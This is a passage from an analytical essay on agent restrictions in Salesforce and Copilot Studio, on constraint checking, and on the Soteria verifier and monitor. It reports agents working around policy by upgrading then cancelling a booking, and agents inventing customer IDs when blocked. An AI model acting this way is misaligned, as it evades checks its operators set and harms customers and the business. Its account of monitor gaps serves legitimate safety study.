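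Salesforce disputed that it had lost trust in LLMs. In *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of its AI business, described the change to Morgan as a matter of control. He said that models follow instructions less consistently as a process gets more complex, and that 90% consistency is not acceptable in finance or healthcare. At the recruitment company Adecco, for example, a model talks to job candidates, but the procedure for deciding whether they qualify has to run exactly as written.

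The two accounts differ less than the argument suggests, because in both, customers who moved from demonstrations to real work found that the models made too many mistakes. Morgan recalls that Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, had put the accuracy of its agents at about 93%. If that meant a 7% error rate on the shop's uncovered requests, a fallback would be worth adding only if a mistake cost less than $7.50/0.07, or about $107. Operators who had assumed a 2% error rate would have set the limit at $375. Operators who learn that a model is worse than they expected can therefore tighten restrictions even while models improve.

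Salesforce, which sells scripts for agents, expects them to become more flexible as companies gather data on how their agents perform. Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* compares an agent to a new intern, who starts with a script and gets more freedom after proving reliable. This is close to the argument that hand-verified plan libraries will erode.

### Microsoft moves away from authored topics

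Microsoft's Copilot Studio, by contrast, started with conversation topics written by its builders, which work much like the plans in the shop's library. According to an early help page, *Orchestrate copilot topics and actions with generative AI (preview)*, the software by default compared the user's message with each topic's trigger phrases and ran the closest match. Generative orchestration, in which a model chooses what to run, was already available, but Microsoft warned that it was a preview feature and not meant for production.

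It then became a standard feature and, by 2026, the default for new agents. In its guidance for developers, Microsoft explains the advantages by saying that hand-written topics multiply and overlap, are expensive to maintain when business rules change, and handle ambiguous requests badly. These reasons match the first two premises of the argument for erosion. Microsoft gives no figures and has a product to sell, but DEC's developers had the same complaints about XCON.

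The next version removed topics altogether. Collab365's *Microsoft rebuilds Copilot Studio for multi-step agents* (2026) dates the announcement to 9 June 2026. At first builders had to opt in, and they could switch back at any time. Microsoft's *Classic vs. new agent experience* recommended the older version to anyone who needed precise control over a conversation.

On 3 August the new version's underlying software, the "GitHub Copilot harness", became generally available. A harness is the program that runs a model as an agent, determining when to call it, what to send it and which tool to use next. According to *Copilot Studio Harnesses* (Pentyala, 2026), this one breaks a goal into steps and looks for another route when a step fails, while the older "standard harness" follows the paths the builder wrote. In the new version, skills replace topics.

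Microsoft has kept both its standard harness and its new one. In September, Microsoft's *New and improved* told customers to choose whichever suited the job. By late November, the company had renamed the new one the Microsoft Copilot harness and was still publishing advice on the standard one, which it described as built for conversation.

Salesforce and Microsoft started from opposite approaches but now sell fairly similar mixed systems, in which the model interprets requests and does the flexible work while fixed procedures handle the actions that must not go wrong. Microsoft recommends strictly authored steps for irreversible actions such as payments, human approval for medium-risk ones, and free planning for the rest. The cost model led to much the same division. Either product is a strict plan library only if the customer configures it that way.

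### How a default spreads

Microsoft doesn't move existing agents to the new harness, and builders can't transfer an agent between the old harness and the new one, so an operator with a well-tested set of topics keeps it. The change affects new agents, because the new harness had become their default by August, according to Licensing School's *Copilot Studio Licensing Guide* (2026).

Suppose companies run 10,000 agents, all built from topics, and each year they retire 20% of their agents and build 4,000 new ones. If 80% of the new agents use a default without topics, agents with topics make up about 48% of the total after three years. If only 20% use that default, the share is 87%. In both cases, companies haven't loosened any existing agents, so none has eroded under this report's definition, but a smaller share of agents use hand-written plans.

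A default matters most when the builder has no strong opinion. Someone making a first agent for the shop may never have heard of topics, and will describe the returns policy in English because the screen prompts for a description. Nobody at the shop has then weighed the harm of a mistake against the effort of a stored plan, so the premise that operators choose by weighing the two fails in a way that favours erosion of plan libraries.

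Cost may even push companies toward hand-written plans. Overfield points out in *Copilot Studio's New Harness Plans Its Own Steps* that customers pay more for the new harness because the agent plans for itself. The standard harness is free until the builder publishes the agent, while Microsoft charges for the new one from the first draft, including for every test. A company that looked only at Microsoft's bill would choose the standard harness, but it would also have to pay someone to write the topics. That expense comes out of the wages budget, where it is easier to overlook or harder to get approved.

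A customer who wants explicit flows still has several options:

- **Build on the standard harness.** The customer has to decide this at the start, since the agent can't move later. The customer should also check the orchestration setting, because the classic version allows generative orchestration too.
- **Put the plan in a workflow.** On the new harness, builders can write a fixed sequence of steps and give it to the agent as a tool. If the refund workflow is the only way to reach the payment system, and it checks the order records itself, every payment still follows a plan that a person wrote, however freely the agent talks.
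- **Put the agent in a workflow.** The fixed sequence runs the process and calls the agent for one step, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a broken lamp.
- **Describe the flow in a skill.** This takes the least work and gives the weakest control. The newsletter powerplatstack, in *Copilot Studio's New Harness*, advises companies with tightly regulated conversations to test this option hard before relying on it.

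According to a Microsoft notice reposted by the IT company itelio, customers with one older type of licence can keep building classic agents, which run without generative AI. Microsoft also announced in the notice that it would end support for building them inside Microsoft Teams after 30 June 2026, although customers could still use the web version.

All of these options last only as long as the vendor maintains them. Pentyala reports that Microsoft still fully supports standard agents, and Microsoft has given no date for retiring them. If Microsoft does retire them, its customers will have to rebuild their topics elsewhere. powerplatstack describes moving from the old version to the new as "a real project rather than a settings change". DEC had more control over XCON because it could rewrite XCON's rules in its own language.

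### The same operator at two dates

To tell whether operators are loosening their restrictions, we need to observe the same operator at least twice, at different times. Neither a survey from 2025 nor a vendor's list of features provides that.

Salesforce's article about interns describes one such case without giving dates. The company gave its own service agent a broad instruction to be helpful, and the agent began recommending competitors' software to customers. Salesforce then banned it from mentioning any other company's product. This stopped the agent from answering customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned, so the company replaced the ban with a looser instruction to act in the customer's interest while remaining a Salesforce employee. Another Salesforce agent, which quizzed sales staff on new products, kept drifting into obscure technical details until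 the company added fixed controls.

In both cases, Salesforce reacted to what the agent did, and the first version turned out to be too free. It did not loosen a restriction in either case because a better model had arrived. Salesforce chose these stories to promote a product that adds controls, so they can't show whether tightening or loosening is more common.

The clearest dated case of erosion involves human review rather than plans. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review had become less common by April 2026 as output grew. But code is unusual because automated tests can catch many of its faults.

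Pan and colleagues found that research prototypes took many more steps on their own than deployed agents did. The researchers read this as a sign that developers experiment with autonomy and then reduce it before release. The prototypes and the deployed agents are different systems, so the difference could also mean that companies release only simple agents.

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers on building and maintaining agents and found many controlled tests but much less evidence from sustained operation.

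Interviewing the same teams again would be far more informative than surveying new ones. If interviews with 20 new teams found 12 fixed workflows instead of 16, the difference could easily be due to chance with samples this small. If Pan and colleagues went back to their original 20 teams and found that four had dropped their fixed workflow and none had adopted one, chance would be a less likely explanation. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all four would be toward more freedom only one time in 16. An operator can learn even more from its own logs by tracking the share of payments that came from approved plans before and after each change of model.

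### What holds a restriction in place

Operators keep a restriction they chose for their own benefit until it stops benefiting them. Outside rules can make the restriction last longer, depending on what those rules require.

Many rules require a result or a reason but don't specify the method. A US lender that turns down an applicant must be able to give the specific reasons. A fixed lending procedure makes this easy, since the lender can point to the step the applicant failed. But a lender whose agent planned its own review could also comply if the agent recorded the true reasons for its decision.

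An auditor also wants evidence that the shop authorised each payment, and a plan with a manager's name on it is convenient evidence. Vendors are developing other kinds of evidence. Since July 2026, Copilot Studio has given every new agent its own identity in Microsoft's access-control system, and administrators can export records of what an agent did and which tools it used. If these records improve, auditors will have less need for the plan.

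Companies mostly meet security needs by limiting agents' access. Teams in Pan and colleagues' study let agents read live systems but not change them, or gave an agent only the permissions of the person using it. Such limits also contain the damage from prompt injection. They would work just as well if the agent wrote all of its own plans, so they don't give companies a reason to keep a plan library. Certification can also leave an agent's plans unchecked. Microsoft now certifies servers that connect agents to outside services, but the certification covers only the connection and doesn't show customers how an agent will use it.

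The US rule on airline checklists is an example of a rule that requires the procedure itself. Part 121 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers scheduled airlines, requires each airline to provide a cockpit check procedure, approved by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for every type of aircraft it flies. The procedure must include everything the crew has to check before starting the engines, taking off and landing, and in engine and system emergencies. Pilots must follow the procedure, and it must be designed so that they don't have to rely on memory.

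The airline pays to maintain its checklists. The manufacturer normally supplies the originals and revises them when it learns of a problem, but the airline has to adapt them to its own fleet, keep its manuals current and train its crews. Its competitors have to do the same, so no US airline can offer cheaper tickets by flying without checklists, and the competitive pressure in Gwern's argument doesn't push airlines to drop them.

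In an emergency that needs an immediate decision, the regulations let the captain depart from prescribed procedures as far as safety requires, but the captain must then send the FAA a written report. In January 2009, an Airbus A320 leaving New York hit a flock of geese and lost thrust in both engines at less than 3,000 feet. The airline's checklist for losing both engines was written for a failure above 20,000 feet, where the crew would have far more time to work through it. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, started the auxiliary power unit before asking for the checklist. The first officer got through only part of it before they landed on the Hudson River, and everyone on board survived. US accident investigators concluded that starting the power unit early had helped because it kept the aircraft's electrical power and flight controls working normally.

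Aviation solves this coverage problem by having a trained person in the cockpit with the authority to improvise. An agent with a strict plan library does the same when it passes unusual requests to staff. But the captain is already there and paid for, whereas each request the shop's agent passes on costs another $8.

People sometimes skip checklists they are required to follow. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit skipped the taxi checklist and took off without extending the flaps, and more than 150 people died. An agent that reads its plans as advice can skip a step in the same way, but it cannot if the plans run as ordinary code.

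The rule has also lasted since the 1960s, even though autopilots have become much more capable. Manufacturers used the new technology to improve the checklists instead of replacing them. On the Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, the checklist appears on a screen, and the aircraft's sensors can confirm that the crew has completed some of the items.

This arrangement is stable because mistakes can kill hundreds of people, a regulator inspects the procedures, and all competitors bear the cost. None of these conditions applies to the shop. EU law gives most online shoppers 14 days to change their minds and generally requires the shop to refund them within 14 days of hearing from them, but it doesn't prescribe how the shop processes the refund. A shop could replace its whole library with runtime generation and still comply with that law, provided it refunded customers on time.

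## Checking constraints instead of plans

The EU's refund law sets conditions that a refund must meet, such as a deadline, but doesn't list the steps that the shop must follow. An operator can control its agent in the same way. People check the conditions, the model writes the plans, and software rejects any plan that breaks a condition. If the operator replaces its plan library with such a system, how much control it gives up depends on how well a list of conditions can substitute for a plan.

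### One plan and three constraints

The shop's stored refund plan sets a single course: send a label, wait for the parcel, pay the card, confirm. Three constraints could replace it:

- The shop never refunds more on an order than the customer paid for it.
- Refunds go only to the card or account that paid.
- The shop pays only after the warehouse has recorded the returned item.

The stored plan satisfies all the constraints, and so do many others. The agent could have a courier collect the item, refund one lamp of a pair, or give a customer in hospital another week to post the parcel. Nobody has to foresee these requests and write a plan for each.

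Constraints also apply to combinations of plans. The limit on the total refund stops the agent from paying twice when it falls back on the plan for broken items or combines any other plans. Reviewers therefore don't have to read every possible course of action to rule out a double refund.

But the list contains less than the plan did. It needs an exception for broken items, which the shop doesn't want back. It also doesn't require the agent to do anything, so an agent that ignored every customer would comply. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026) report this problem in *SEVerA*, where they had a model write whole agent programs under formal requirements. Many programs that met the requirements did very badly at the task. The shop therefore needs a rule that every request ends in a refund, a refusal with reasons or a handover to staff.

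### Configurators after XCON

XCON's rules mixed facts about parts with instructions about what to do next, which made them harder to maintain. Later configurators separated the two. *A Short History of Configuration Technologies*, by Hotz, Felfernig and colleagues, illustrates the difference with two whole numbers, x and y, from 1 to 10. The rule "if x = 10, then y = 9" picks one pair of values. The constraint x > y allows 45 pairs and leaves the choice to a search program. The outcome of a set of rules can also depend on the order in which they run. Developers using constraints can change the facts about a product without changing the search program.

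AT&T's PROSE, first released in 1990, worked this way. It configured telephone equipment. One product, a system for routing digital signals, filled up to nine frames, or "bays", and had perhaps more than 100,000 possible configurations. Wright and colleagues wrote each product's limits as "compatibility rules". For example, two kinds of circuit pack share the seven slots on one type of shelf, so a customer who orders two of one kind can have at most five of the other. A separate program searched for designs with the right capacity that fitted in one bay, then in two, and so on.

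The separation made each change easier, because changing a rule affected only a small piece of code, but it didn't reduce the number of changes. For some products, the yearly rate of change approached XCON's 40 to 50%. When developers loaded the product descriptions, the software flagged contradictions between them. After a major redesign of the signal-routing system, the team changed only the product knowledge, and salespeople, engineers and order clerks all got the new version at once.

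With a little help, product experts could follow the formal descriptions of this knowledge, and reviewing them with the developers often cleared up misunderstandings. PROSE also used this knowledge to test configurations that customers had put together by hand. An operator could likewise check its stored plans against its constraints. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes one program that checked 18 agent workflows and found that 55% failed a policy on human approval.

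Wright and colleagues, who built PROSE, don't report how many hours maintaining it took. Only 15% of the code in their first configurator was product knowledge. The rest was ordinary software that also had to be maintained, though most of it could be reused for other products. Engineers at Siemens wrote a similar account of 25 years of constraint-based configurators there. Because the builders wrote both accounts, they are better evidence that such systems can last than that they take little work to maintain.

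### How Soteria checks a plan

*Soteria*, from November 2026, applies the idea to language-model agents. A model first turns a company's written policy and the descriptions of its tools into formal rules. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the rules and add missing ones. Some rules are contracts for single tools, which state what must hold before a call and what the tool guarantees afterwards. Others restrict the sequence of calls. For example, an airline's rule against cancelling a booking after the customer has flown part of it becomes

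∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.id = c.id ∧ c′.result = true

Before every cancellation, the agent must have checked the same booking and confirmed that the customer had not yet flown. Likewise, under the shop's rule about returned items, the warehouse must have recorded the return before the agent makes a payment.

When a request arrives, the model writes a plan in a small formal language with steps, branches and conditions. Before the agent uses any tool, an automated prover checks that every call meets its contract, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys every rule. In one example, the plan looks up a booking, confirms that the customer made it in the last 24 hours, and cancels it. The prover rejects this plan because no step checks whether any flights have already been flown. The model gets an explanation and tries again, up to eight times. If no version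 passes, the agent goes ahead with the best partly verified plan.

That is acceptable because a monitor also checks each call during execution against the rules and everything the agent has done so far. It blocks any call that would break a rule, and the agent can then use the plan to find another way to continue. The monitor wouldn't be enough alone, because it can stop a forbidden action but can't ensure that a required one follows later, such as reading a file back after writing it.

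Normally the agent may depart from its plan as long as it obeys the rules. In a strict mode, it may make only the calls that a fully verified plan allows. If a customer asked it to look up a second booking halfway through a cancellation, strict mode would block the lookup even though it is harmless.

Stored plans still have a role in this design. Soteria keeps a library of verified "sub-plans" for standard procedures, such as cancelling a booking, which the model combines into larger plans. In a test on airline tasks, 65 of 68 planning attempts (96%) produced a fully verified plan with the library, compared with 38 of 60 (63%) without it. A model helped write the sub-plans and the prover checked them, so they are not necessarily hand-verified. But the test shows that a library can be useful even when the model is free to write its own plans.

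### The test results

The researchers tested the system with four models on 207 tasks: 50 in airline customer service, 114 in retail customer service, and 43 longer jobs with files, documents and a command line. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models.

| Tasks | Completed, no safeguards | Successful, no safeguards | Successful, best rival safeguard | Successful, Soteria |
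|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

Across all models and task sets, Soteria beat the best alternative by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. It followed the rules in every task, while no alternative did so in more than 93% of tasks.

The perfect compliance shows that software can enforce a set of rules, but not that the rules are right. The monitor blocks every call that would break a rule, and the researchers scored compliance with the same rules. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

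The gains in success are more informative. Without safeguards, Opus often gave up on retail tasks. It made the change the customer needed in only 57% of the tasks that called for one, and handed 23 tasks to a human. With a verified plan of what to do and when, it made a change in every task that needed one. Each unnecessary handover costs the shop $8.

Other results were weaker. Opus completed 30.2% of the file and document tasks without safeguards but only 18.6% with them. Many of the rules for these tasks concerned procedure, such as listing a folder before writing to it, so an operator who cared only about the finished work might prefer the unrestricted agent. In five repeated runs on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer planning attempts, Soteria averaged 50.8% and a competing system that only monitors actions averaged 48.0%, a difference small enough to be chance.

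Verification also costs money. With Opus, an airline task cost 80 cents instead of 32, because the model writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. Suppose the shop's cost of generating a plan rises in the same proportion, from 50 cents to $1.25. In return, the constraints catch three-quarters of the 2% of plans that are wrong, and staff handle those requests for $8 each. A fallback is then cheaper than staff if

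1.25 + 0.015 × 8 + 0.005L < 8,

which means that L, the average loss from a wrong action, must be below $1,326. Without the constraints, the limit was $375. Good constraints therefore increase the pressure on a strict library, because they make generated plans safer to use.

### What the rules leave out

The published airline and retail rules show how a formula can be weaker than the policy behind it. The airline pays compensation of $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the formula accepts either amount in either case. An agent could pay a family of four $400 for a delay instead of $200 and still satisfy the formula. The retail policy requires a refund to go to a payment method from the customer's profile or from the order. For the second option, the formula checks only that the agent has looked up the order, so the agent could refund any card. In both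 cases the English sentence is correct, so a reviewer who reads only the English would miss the mistake. *Soteria* abbreviates some of its formulas, so the working versions may be stricter.

A plan can also contain knowledge that the constraints lack. In a sample plan for cancellations, an insured passenger can cancel for health or weather reasons. The corresponding rule requires only that the passenger is insured, so an insured passenger who has changed their mind would also qualify.

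Other plans obey every rule and still do harm. During the tests, an agent without safeguards upgraded a booking to business class, which the airline lets customers cancel, and then cancelled it. The researchers call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. The monitor would have blocked this attempt because the agent hadn't checked whether any of the flights had already been flown. But if the agent had made that check and looked up the booking again after the upgrade, it seems that none of the 24 airline rules would have stopped it. A manager who read the plan would probably have questioned upgrading a flight before cancelling it.

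The proof also depends on accurate descriptions of the tools. Suppose the shop's payment service is described as paying once per call, but it sometimes pays twice when the connection fails. The prover would still approve a plan that relies on that description. Soteria stops if a tool returns a result that breaks its contract, but by then the tool has run, and a duplicate payment might not appear in the result.

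*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, which surveys 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents, calls specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, 96.1% of the formal planning problems that GPT-4o wrote from plain English were valid in form, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. These models are old, and current ones probably do much better. But the survey's warning about "false assurance" still applies, because a prover that works from a wrong rule will approve a bad plan in the same way as a good one. The survey advises teams to test their specifications, version them and have colleagues review them, much as they would with code.

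The survey also includes evidence that blocking bad actions may not lead to good results. In one study of customer-service agents, safeguards stopped up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the safeguards blocked one route, the agents tried others, such as inventing customer IDs. The survey rates this finding as very low certainty because it comes from a single study of two open-weight models in a narrow domain.

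Soteria's results are much better, perhaps because a blocked agent already has a verified plan to return to. A second system, by Banerjee and colleagues, also suggests that a verified fallback helps. It discards any model output that breaks its contract and uses the fallback if necessary. With a small open model, they reported no violations and a 52.6% pass rate on a version of the airline tasks. Their method also relies on checker programs that the user must supply and trust.

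### Would the constraints erode too?

Constraints could erode in the same ways as plans, through exceptions, careless review or neglect. They have some advantages, however. Let Aᵢ be the set of plans that satisfy constraint i. The agent may then use only the plans in

A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ.

Adding a constraint can shrink this set but never enlarge it, so a reviewer only has to check whether the new constraint blocks something the shop wants to allow. XCON's maintainers could not limit their review this way, because a new rule could change when the old ones ran.

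Constraints may also need fewer changes. If the shop switches couriers, it has to edit every plan that mentions the old one, but the limit on refunds stays the same. If it extends its returns period from 30 days to 60, it may have to change hundreds of plans but only one constraint. If the shop had 50 constraints and 40% of them changed each year, the same rate as in its plan library, it would make 20 changes a year. Even at two full days each, they would take 320 hours, a fifth of the time that its 1,000 plans need. Each change deserves that much care because a mistake in a constraint can affect every request, not just those that use a particular plan.

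PROSE is a reason not to expect too much from checking constraints. Its constraints described the products themselves, so they changed whenever the products did. Some had no technical basis and existed because marketing wanted them. Constraint sets also grow. Hotz and colleagues list the increasing size and complexity of product models as a challenge for later configurators, whose developers needed special tools to find conflicts and errors in the models.

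Exceptions are probably the main danger, because they enlarge the set of permitted plans. The shop might let the agent pay before an item comes back if the item is broken, then if it cost less than $20, then if the courier is on strike. Customers complain when a constraint is too strict but not when it is too loose, so the shop may forget to remove the exception for the strike once the strike is over.

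Careless review is possible here too, especially if a model drafts the constraints. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio et al., 2025) aims to make this review easier for people without technical training. It turns a user's request into formal rules, then translates them back into plain English for the user to approve. Users set how strict each rule should be with sliders, and a model checker tests the plan against the result. In a study with 12 participants, these features improved ratings of the plans and the system. But a plain-English version of the airline's compensation rule would have looked correct. Sliders also make it very easy to loosen a restriction, which does no harm when people plan their own day but would if a shop employee wanted to clear a backlog of refunds.

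Better models give operators less reason to remove constraints than to remove plans, because removing constraints saves less. Once somebody has written the rules, checking a call takes almost no time. In Soteria's tests, the monitor even made the agent faster, because it stopped mistakes before the agent had to recover from them. An operator has most reason to remove a constraint that often blocks legitimate requests, and it can loosen that one without changing the others.

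### Open-ended work

Product configurators are a good guide for tasks that have a fixed list of parts and clear rules for combining them. PROSE could complete and check a whole design before the factory built anything, and if the customer's wishes conflicted, it let the user decide which to give up. But a refund agent has to act on incomplete information, such as when it sends a return label without knowing whether the parcel will come back, and its customers can lie to it.

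People can turn a refund policy into rules. The retail policy in Soteria's tests needed only 33 rules, which took a few hours to prepare. If a shop instead asks its agent to find out why lamp sales have fallen, nobody can list the conditions that a good answer must satisfy. The shop can forbid the agent to change prices or email customers, but those limits don't help anyone judge whether its explanation is right.

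The file and document tasks were the closest of the three sets to this kind of work. Their rules required the agent, for example, to read a file before editing it or to look at a student's work before grading it, but not to give the right grade. Plan length is another obstacle. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, existing verified systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions, while long software tasks can involve hundreds. Soteria also rejects plans that contain loops, so an agent could not plan to keep revising a report until the figures add up.
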